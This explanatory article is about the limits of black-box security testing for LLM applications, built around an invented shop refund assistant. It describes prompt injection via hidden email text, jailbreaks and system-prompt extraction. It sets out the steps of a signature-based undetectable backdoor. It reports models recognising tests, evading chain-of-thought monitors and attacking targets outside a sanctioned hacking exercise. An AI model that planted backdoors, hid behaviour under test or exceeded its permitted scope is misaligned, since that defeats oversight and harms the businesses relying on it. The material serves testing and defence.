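# The limits of black-box security testing for applications built on large language models

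## What a black-box test is and what it assumes about software

In a black-box security test, a tester attacks a running system with the owner's permission, using only the interface that any outsider can reach. For a website, the tester sends requests and studies the responses, without seeing the source code, server logs or configuration. Companies commission these tests, often called penetration tests, because the tester has roughly the same access as a real attacker and can prove a finding by showing how they got in.

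The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *black box testing* as a method that assumes "no knowledge of the internal structure and implementation detail" of the thing under test. Grey-box testing, defined under *focused testing*, assumes some knowledge, and *White Box Testing* assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge". For software built on a large language model (LLM), some knowledge usually means the logs or the developer's written instructions to the model. Full knowledge means the code and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Few testers have both. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their flaws, reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that most commercial AI systems do not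 provide full access to the model. A company may therefore be unable to commission a white-box test of its application even if it owns all of the application's code.

### The parts of an LLM application

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle. An LLM application is what a developer builds around this cycle. An invented refund assistant for an online shop will illustrate the parts.

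The assistant handles the shop's customer emails. In its system instructions, a page of plain English, the developer tells the model that it works for the shop and may refund an order only where the refund policy allows. When an email arrives, ordinary code looks up the order and fetches the relevant passages of the policy (fetching documents for a model in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation). The code then joins the instructions, the policy passages, the order and the email into one long text and passes it to the model. The model may return a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, a function in the shop's software that the model can trigger by writing its name in an agreed format. One tool looks up orders and another issues refunds. Because the model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, the assistant counts as an agent. Many applications also have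 guardrails, separate checks on what enters or leaves the model, which are usually language models themselves. The refund assistant starts out without any.

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts such parts into three layers. The system shell holds the interfaces, the tools and the code that handles retries and timeouts. Prompt orchestration assembles the text and tracks the conversation. The inference core is the model with its settings. Behaviour becomes less predictable from the shell to the core, and testing becomes harder and more expensive.

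Suppose a customer who is owed nothing sends the shop an email with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, written in white text on a white background. A human clerk would not see the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the email. In this example, the unguarded model follows the instruction in 5% of trials, a figure invented for illustration. A trial is one complete run of one attack, from the arrival of the email to its final effect, which here is whether money leaves the shop's account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, also calls each attempt at a task a trial, and recommends several per task because outputs vary between runs.

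### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The white line is a prompt injection, which is text from an attacker that the model follows as if it were an instruction. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies prompt injections by how the text reaches the application. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In an indirect one, the attacker plants the text in something the application will read later, such as a web page or a document, and the victim is often the application's own user. Bullwinkel's team describes an assistant that summarises a person's emails. A scammer sends that person an email with a hidden instruction, which causes the assistant to include a malicious link in its summary.

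The refund email is also an indirect injection, because the assistant works for the shop and the email is material it processes. The distinction between indirect and direct injection is less clear when the sender also reads the replies and can adjust the next attempt.

A jailbreak is a direct attack that aims to get around restrictions on what the model may produce, such as its refusal to give dangerous advice. The categories overlap because an injection can contain a jailbreak. For a shop, the distinction matters mainly in deciding what to test, since a model that never gives dangerous advice may still issue refunds it shouldn't.

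### Four assumptions and how they fare

*Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, a post by a penetration testing manager at the security firm NVISO, lists four assumptions behind conventional testing: a tester can define the correct output for a given input, behaviour is deterministic (the same input gives the same result), the logic is mainly in source code, and security boundaries are explicit. Large systems never fully met these assumptions, but they came close enough for testers to build a profession on them. All four hold less well for LLM applications, some much less than others.

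Software testers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether a test passes or fails. For a function that calculates a 10% discount, the oracle can check that an input of 100 returns 10. A meeting summary is harder to check because three bullet points and a two-paragraph account may both be right. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) argues that an oracle for LLM software should often combine verdicts from many runs of the same input. How to combine them depends on the requirement. A politeness test might pass if most runs are polite, while a test of a strict output format should fail on a single violation.

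Most security requirements are strict in this sense, so the first assumption holds better than it might appear to. A tester can check the shop's payment records to see whether a run broke the rule "no refund without a valid claim," even though nobody can write down the one correct reply to a customer. Violations are harder to judge when the harm lies in the wording, such as when an assistant reveals half of its instructions in paraphrase.

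A rule that fails on a single violation helps only if the violation occurs during testing. In web testing it usually does, and a developer who follows the tester's written steps sees the same result. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that conventional programs can also vary, for instance when several processes run at once, but engineers can usually control or analyse that variation. Language models vary in normal operation because the software picks tokens partly at random, to a degree set by the temperature. A tester who sends the refund email once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues call traditional vulnerabilities "usually reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". With harmful model output, by contrast, they write that a tester who has found a prompt that works may not know why it worked or how likely it is to work again.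 They were writing about offensive and dangerous content, but both uncertainties also apply to the refund email.

To find out why the white text worked, a developer would normally look at the code. If changing an order number in a web address opens a stranger's order, the code lacks a permission check, and the developer can add one. No line in the refund assistant's code makes it obey white text. That tendency comes from the model's training, together with the wording of the instructions and whatever else is in the text at the time. Dobslaw and colleagues conclude that swapping the model, adjusting the temperature or editing the prompt creates a new system under test, which may behave differently on the same input. Even if the shop left its own code untouched from March to April, a test from March might not describe April's assistant, because the model's supplier could have replaced the model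 with a new version.

The assumption of explicit boundaries fits applications built on large language models least well. A conventional web shop takes outside input in a limited number of places, such as the login form and the search box, and a tester can list them. The refund assistant receives its instructions, the policy and the email as one run of tokens, so every source of text is also a possible source of commands. The actions available through the model can be hard to list as well. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 had overlapping routes to similar powers, for example through a command line, a browser and plug-ins. A control on one route may therefore leave another open. They inspected the projects' files and do not present these routes as confirmed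 vulnerabilities.

A tester cannot make up for the missing boundary with a longer list of attacks either. NVISO describes a team whose chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its instructions. The team tested it against known jailbreaks, and the coverage looked fine. Two days after launch, a user extracted the instructions by varying a familiar trick in a way the test suite did not include.

### SQL injection and prompt injection

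Testers from web security tend to compare this with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, and if that text contains SQL, the database may execute it. An attacker can then read or alter the whole database through an ordinary form field. NIST describes the flaw behind many attacks on LLM applications as similar, since in both cases data and instructions share a channel.

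The likeness is real, but it does not extend to the remedy. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command. This removes the cause of SQL injection, but not all developers use parameterised queries. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, issued an alert with the FBI after attackers exploited SQL injection in a file transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations, and observed that manufacturers were still shipping the defect after two decades of documentation.

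David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. A model only predicts the next token and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Developers can mark an email as data or train the model to give instructions priority. Both make attacks harder, but the underlying mechanism still does not enforce the distinction. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its powers, and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

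The post recommends designing the application to limit damage by giving a model no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. If this rule were applied strictly, the assistant would lose access to the refund tool whenever it read a customer's email, and fixed code or a member of staff would have to approve the payment.

For the tester, the comparison breaks down earlier, at the stage of finding the flaw. *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group and dated April 2024, is an early description of the problem by a practitioner. A tester looking for SQL injection sends text containing SQL and watches the response, because a vulnerable application responds differently from a sound one. Selvi tried the same approach on a small LLM application, with an input meant to make it always answer "Secure". It answered "Insecure",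 which in an SQL test would suggest that the application was protected. Selvi then sent the identical input several more times, and the injection worked.

This demonstration used one prompt and does not estimate how common such cases are, but it shows that a failed attack does not prove the application secure. Selvi advised repeating each attack, or slight variations of it, and then verifying any apparent success, since a model can invent the evidence. Thorough coverage takes longer when the model is less deterministic or the target permits fewer connections, so Selvi suggests that the client and tester agree on both.

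### What can still be tested in the ordinary way

Much of the refund assistant is ordinary software. NVISO lists authentication, input validation, output filtering and rate limiting as parts that stay deterministic, at least where fixed code does the filtering. Ma and colleagues consider unit, integration and stress tests directly applicable to the whole system shell. A tester needs no statistics to check whether one customer can open another's order or whether the shop accepts a forged login. Likewise, if the refund function is supposed to reject a second refund on the same order, a developer can check this by calling it twice.

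They also find serious flaws. In one application that used generative AI to process video, Bullwinkel's team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used video component. An attacker could upload a crafted file to make the server send requests to internal resources. The flaw and its fix were both conventional. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

Ordinary code and the model are not cleanly separated, because plenty of code exists to act on what the model writes. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, traced this dependence through ten large open-source agents. On average, about 22% of the lines of code and about 32% of the branches (the points where a program chooses between paths) depended on model output. The developers' own tests exercised fewer than half of the model-dependent lines. When Xiong and colleagues generated further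 tests for this code, they found 88 previously unknown bugs. A developer can test such code conventionally by feeding it fixed, made-up model outputs, which removes the randomness but requires access to the code.

Of the 157 projects that Dai and colleagues reviewed, 87.3% had conventional tests and 5.1% had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. Conventional tests are useful because many agent failures begin as ordinary bugs, such as a program parsing a tool argument incorrectly.

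A black-box tester, however, cannot always test the ordinary parts directly. In this case, the tester can call the refund function only through the model. If the model does not pass on a request for a refund larger than the order, the tester does not learn whether the function would have rejected it, and the model may pass on the same request in a later trial.

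## Why reading the code does not reveal what the model will do

A tester who can reach the refund function only through the model might ask the shop for its source code. Reading it would settle fewer of the questions that testing leaves open than it would with conventional software, where the code determines what happens to every input, including those that nobody tried.

### What a reviewer finds in the source

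The code that deals with the model is short. One function assembles the text, the next line sends it to the model, and a handler examines the reply. If the reply requests a refund, the handler calls the refund function with the order number and amount the model wrote. Otherwise it sends the reply to the customer. A reviewer can follow every path through this code and still not know which emails lead to a refund.

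The model's decision comes from its weights. To choose each token, the software turns the text into lists of numbers and combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer, until every token in the vocabulary has a score. An honest complaint and an email with hidden white text go through the same arithmetic, which contains no step such as "if the parcel arrived damaged, allow a refund" that a reviewer could read or correct.

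The shop's refund rule is an English sentence in the instructions, and such a sentence only changes how likely the model is to behave a certain way. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, the UK AI Security Institute describes giving the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment and checking whether it attacked internet targets outside the exercise. The model did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A working network block in code would have prevented all of these attacks, and a reviewer could have confirmed that by reading the code.

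Large changes in behaviour can also come with almost no change in the source code. If the shop's developers switch to a newer model, a reviewer comparing the two versions of the code may see only a new model name. OpenAI reports in the same card that robustness to indirect prompt injection, measured against the company's own automated attacker, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI credits training against such attacks, which changes the model's weights rather than the application's code.

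Test coverage stops being informative for the same reason. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, and it is useful because branches sort inputs into groups. If the code rejects any refund above the value of the order, a tester can try one amount below the limit, one at it and one above, and expect other amounts to behave likewise. The model's code doesn't sort inputs into visible groups. Processing a single email executes nearly all the code that does the arithmetic, so coverage is near 100% when the tester has learned about only one email.

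A tester also cannot try every text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible emails of 200 tokens. Conventional programs also accept more inputs than anyone can test, but their code shows which differences between inputs matter. Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether a politer version of an email would get a different decision. NVISO's chatbot team thought its coverage looked fine after testing a list of known jailbreaks, but the list had no fixed relation to what the model might do.

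### Instructions and data in one stream

A reviewer looking for SQL injection can find the line of code that causes it. After a developer replaces that line with a parameterised query, the reviewer can confirm the fix by reading the new code.

The refund assistant's code has a similar line, which joins the email to the instructions, but the developer cannot remove it because the model accepts only one sequence of tokens. Many suppliers let developers submit instructions and messages in separate fields, but their software merges the fields into one sequence, with special marker tokens between them, before the model processes them. The markers are also input to the model, and they have an effect only because of its training.

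In the December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes prompt injection to developers joining trusted and untrusted text, then treating the response as though a robust boundary had separated the two. Engineers have dealt with similar confusions elsewhere by enforcing a separation, as in some ARM processors, which tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the tags. Language models have no such mechanism to enforce their marker tokens.

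A reviewer can see that the shop tries to make up for this by putting tags around the email, telling the model to ignore commands inside it, and perhaps filtering for known attack phrases. David C is wary of such filters because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. How well the tags and the instruction work depends on the model's weights, so the reviewer can't tell from the code how often they will stop an attack.

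A reviewer can learn more from the source code about the worst case, which David C describes as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The reviewer can list those tools and read any limits that ordinary code places on them. If the refund function never pays more than the value of the order, that limit holds whatever the model writes. The shop has to run trials to find out how often an attacker reaches the worst case.

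### Backdoors that no amount of querying will find

Testing a model can also miss behaviour that dishonest trainers have hidden in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications kept out of the training data and finds it accurate, but spot checks like these miss odd behaviour on rare inputs. The company might have built in a backdoor, a secret way to alter any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell the alteration to applicants.

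Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. The dishonest trainer takes an honest classifier *h* and turns it into a backdoored classifier *b* as follows:

1. The trainer treats every input as a pair (*m*, *z*), where *m* is the message and *z* is a part that can change without anyone noticing.
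2. Next to *h*, the trainer adds a check, using the public key, of whether *z* is a valid signature of *m*.
3. If the check fails, *b* gives the same answer as *h*. If it succeeds, *b* gives whatever answer the trainer wants.
4. To use the backdoor, the trainer leaves *m* alone and replaces *z* with a signature of *m*.

Suppose a tester can send *b* any inputs and choose each one based on the earlier answers. The tester will see a difference from *h* only by sending an input that contains a valid signature, which means forging one. Any efficient method of finding the backdoor would therefore break the signature scheme. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can build signatures from any such function, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same unproven assumption. "Undetectable" here means that no efficient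 method has more than a negligible chance of success. A lucky guess remains possible, but a larger testing budget makes no practical difference.

Someone who catches the trainer using the backdoor can see the altered applications but learns nothing from them that helps to alter a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because most natural versions of the construction survive gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights.

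A dishonest programmer could use the same trick in ordinary loan software, and black-box tests would miss it there too, but anyone reviewing the code could find a signature check that the software doesn't need. In a neural network, the check can be encoded in the weights, and for some signature schemes a network of about four layers is enough. Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that this backdoor would fool someone who inspects the weights. They give another construction for that purpose, which works for two kinds of simple network with random weights in a single hidden layer. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems, no efficient method can distinguish the result from a clean network, even with access to all the weights and training data. This second backdoor is easier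 for others to exploit, because anyone who learns how one input was altered can alter others in the same way.

These theorems prove what a malicious trainer could do, but they don't estimate how often anyone has done it. They are about classifiers, not language models that write text and call tools, and the networks in the white-box result are far simpler than a language model.

Ordinary prompt injection also falls outside the theorems. The white text in the refund email needs no secret key, and a tester who keeps sending it will eventually see it work. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly distinguish their backdoors from adversarial examples, inputs that exploit weaknesses left by normal training and that anyone might find. A tester therefore has good reason to keep looking for ordinary weaknesses, but cannot conclude from any number of clean results that the model contains no hidden behaviour.

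In their view, anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. They discuss ways to reduce that risk without detecting the backdoor. One is to require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with properly generated random numbers. Another is to add noise to each input and average the model's answers, which works only if the noise is large compared with the trainer's change to the input.

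### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently under test without anyone having planned it. A conventional program does so only if somebody has written a condition for it, and a reviewer can find that condition in the code.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for these signs in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The card also reports that in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, which makes the signs harder to trust. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who discusses the card's main points in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

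OpenAI's September card reports a test of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 54,218 past tasks from staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model continued each task while another model simulated the tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but the comparison is rough because several models produced that traffic. The simulated runs were fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real run from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%.

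The rates were much higher in more artificial settings. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, put GPT-6 Astra through six scenarios designed to reveal deception or sabotage. The model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the setting that allows the most reasoning. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model in either direction, partly because of these mentions and partly because it had only three days.

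It is harder to establish that awareness of being tested changes what a model does. OpenAI writes in a post that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, and cites work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. The Codex simulation is more reassuring. GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness. The improvement therefore isn't explained by awareness that the models stated, though the calculation cannot rule out an effect from awareness they didn't state.

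A test could also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it mistakes its surroundings for a toy environment. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks.

These figures come from tests of whether a model misbehaves on its own, so they do not show whether a model resists prompt injection better when it treats an email as a test. Still, anyone testing the refund assistant has reason to avoid obvious cues. An email from "Test Customer" about order 12345, sent to a copy of the shop with no other orders, differs from real mail in ways the model could detect. If it did detect them, a black-box tester would probably not find out, because many applications do not show users the chain of thought.

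### Reading the weights instead

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. A complete explanation would let a reviewer check a model's weights the way they check code. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards this by breaking networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand unwanted behaviour in its models and catch it as it happens. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's team had also turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

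Researchers can explain some individual behaviours. One study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who announce a harmful purpose. The model correctly answered all 129 of the study's two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came first. The researchers traced much of the drop to a single feature, a pattern of activity associated with refusing, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

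The intervention is good evidence that the researchers had found a real cause, though they presented the work as preliminary. They also started with a behaviour they already knew how to trigger, whereas someone reviewing the refund assistant would have to find the emails that trigger a wrongful refund when nobody knows what those emails look like.

Other tools show more of a model's internal activity, but less precisely. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. The Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation by measuring how small changes there affect what comes later. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions in a text add enough noise to corrupt the average the lens relies on. Their improved version discards the worst of this data and filters out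 spurious words. It detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but a reviewer still could not conclude that a concept played no part because it was missing from the readout.

Lindsey worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor the model's internals.

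These monitoring tools inspect activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. Unlike code review, even a perfect readout of them would cover only the run under inspection. It might show that the white text influenced a refund in that run, but it would not list the other emails that could have the same effect. The shop could not use these tools if it rents its model through a supplier's interface, because it would have access to neither the weights nor the activations.

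## Why the same attack gives different results

The shop and its tester cannot inspect the model's internals, so they have to send the white-text email to learn what it does. In the refund example, the email succeeds in 5% of trials, although its text and the model's weights are the same every time. Most of the variation arises because the software makes a random draw for every token. A smaller part comes from rounding errors, which depend on how busy the supplier's computers are.

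### From scores to a token

The scores that a model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary can be any positive or negative numbers. The software converts them into probabilities with a function called softmax. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of choosing it is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

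The software then draws a token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, represents the probabilities as segments laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1. The software generates a number in that range and picks the token whose segment contains it. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm. A starting value, called the seed, determines the generator's entire output.

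In one example, a support agent's next token could begin an order look-up, an escalation to staff, a clarifying question or a denial, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 respectively. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across these options. The look-up's probability falls from 86.9% at temperature 0.5 to 63.7% at 1 and 45.3% at 2, while the denial's rises from 0.1% to 7.9% over the same range.

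A security tester is usually interested in the unlikely option. Suppose the next token begins either a refusal or compliance with the attack, and refusal scores 4 points higher. The formula then gives compliance a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4/*T*)):

- At temperature 0.5, exp(8) is about 2,981, so compliance has a probability of 0.03%, or 1 in 3,000.
- At temperature 1, exp(4) is about 54.6, which gives 1.8%, or 1 in 56.
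- At temperature 2, exp(2) is about 7.4, which gives 11.9%, or 1 in 8.

The model, the attack and the scores are the same in all three cases. If the refund email's success also depended on a single token, a success rate of 5% at temperature 1 would imply a score gap of about 2.9 points. With the same gap, the rate would be 0.3% at temperature 0.5 and 18.7% at temperature 2. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, criticizes most papers for neither fixing nor reporting the temperature, although it affects measured attack success.

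Developers can also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. In top-p sampling, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, as few as needed for their probabilities to add up to at least *p*. With *p* set to 0.95, this removes compliance from the two-option case at temperature 1, because refusal alone has a probability of 98.2%. At temperature 2, refusal has a probability of only 88.1%, so compliance keeps its 1 in 8 chance. A tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether compliance has been removed or is just rare.

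A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software treats it as a special case and always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. In the two-option case, this would produce a refusal every time.

### How one token changes the outcome

Each chosen token affects the scores of all the tokens after it. The first few tokens of the refund assistant's output may begin either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool. If they begin a request for the refund tool, the most likely continuation is an order number and an amount.

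In an ordinary chatbot, a different token often changes only a word. Hydari and Iqbal explain why it can matter more in an agent, where the software turns the finished text into an action and adds the result to the text for the next step. In their example, two runs are identical until one token differs. One run then looks up the order and the other escalates the case to a staff member, so they continue with different information.

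Whether a model refuses also depends heavily on the first tokens of its answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied seven small open models and examined one, Qwen2.5-7B, more closely. Under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful requests began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of the sampled answers to requests it had refused departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these matched no known refusal opening, while the others refused in different words.

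A model's tendency to refuse is present before it generates the first token. Howard and colleagues could predict almost perfectly, from the model's internal activity at the end of the request, whether greedy decoding would lead to a refusal. Even when the tendency is strong, sampling can still produce the opposite result, because an unlikely early token changes the text that the model continues from.

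Repeated attacks on an agent can differ in more than the model's random sampling, because one attempt can change the conditions for the next. If the first white-text email produces a refund, the shop's database already lists the order as refunded when the second email arrives. Hydari and Iqbal name live data, retrieved documents, stored memory and the clock as further sources of variation that no seed controls. A black-box tester can reduce this problem by using a new order and customer account for each trial, but cannot freeze the rest of the shop's systems.

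### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

The same input often gives different outputs even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, the result rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

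A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, rejects the common explanation that the order of the sums varies mainly because the cores of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, finish in an unpredictable sequence. In the post's test, one large matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a GPU gave results that were identical to the last digit.

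The post attributes the variation to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch to use its hardware efficiently. When the batch is small, the software may split a long sum across cores that would otherwise be idle. When the batch is large, it can leave each sum whole. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server would return exactly the same answers if the same requests arrived together again, but a customer who sends one request cannot arrange that.

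To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and they differed further after that.

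The lab then replaced the kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the chip) with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. The lab had done little to optimise the new kernels.

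Later work confirms that making outputs repeatable slows serving. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's throughput fell by 56% when a single request in a batch needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. It suggests this slowdown may be why operators largely reserve deterministic serving for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 36 times for individual matrix multiplications, and proposes padding batches to a fixed shape so that servers can keep using most of the fast kernels.

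Even with a fixed batch size, outputs can differ because of prefix caching, in which a server stores its calculations for the beginning of a text and reuses them for the next request that begins the same way. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), outputs could differ for this reason even though every request ran alone. A tester who sends the refund email twice could see this effect, since both requests begin with the shop's instructions. Hardware also affects outputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues changed the batch size and the number and type of GPUs under greedy decoding. One reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, because small early differences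 grew over long chains of thought.

A rounding error is more likely to change a decision that was close. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions 50 times in batches with other questions and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations occurred for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The logits, which softmax converts to probabilities, shifted by similar amounts at all probability levels, but softmax dampens the effect near 0 and 1.

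Rounding has a larger effect when the scores for compliance and refusal are close. Suppose, in the two-option case, that it moves the scores 0.1 points in favour of compliance. If refusal led by 4 points, its lead shrinks to 3.9 and, at temperature 1, the probability of compliance rises from 1.8% to 2.0%. If the scores were tied, the same shift raises the probability from 50% to 52.5%. At temperature zero, the model still refuses in the first case, because refusal has the higher score, but the shift makes it comply in the second. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern on four types of chip and in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, with larger variations in larger batches. They used one chip at a time and expect more variation when a model is spread over several.

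### How often a model changes its decision

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; revised October 2026) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes. The study tested four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 requests from two public test sets. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a flip whenever the five answers at one temperature did not all receive the same label.

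| Share of requests with a flip, by temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Across all 20 settings, 24.9% of requests flipped on average. Many of these flips were between refusal and a hedged answer, and the figure falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, perhaps because the models' training left it unclear whether such requests are harmful.

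Raising the temperature made the models' decisions less stable but did not increase overall compliance. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen thinks this may be because some answers became too incoherent to be useful. The two-option case leaves out such answers because it allows only clean refusal or clean compliance.

Some of the flips at temperature zero came from the serving software or the judge rather than the models. All five answers were identical for 73.4% of requests to Llama but only 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5, so the serving software clearly introduced some variation. The judge also assigned different labels to identical answers for 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's five answers matched, so at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero were measurement errors.

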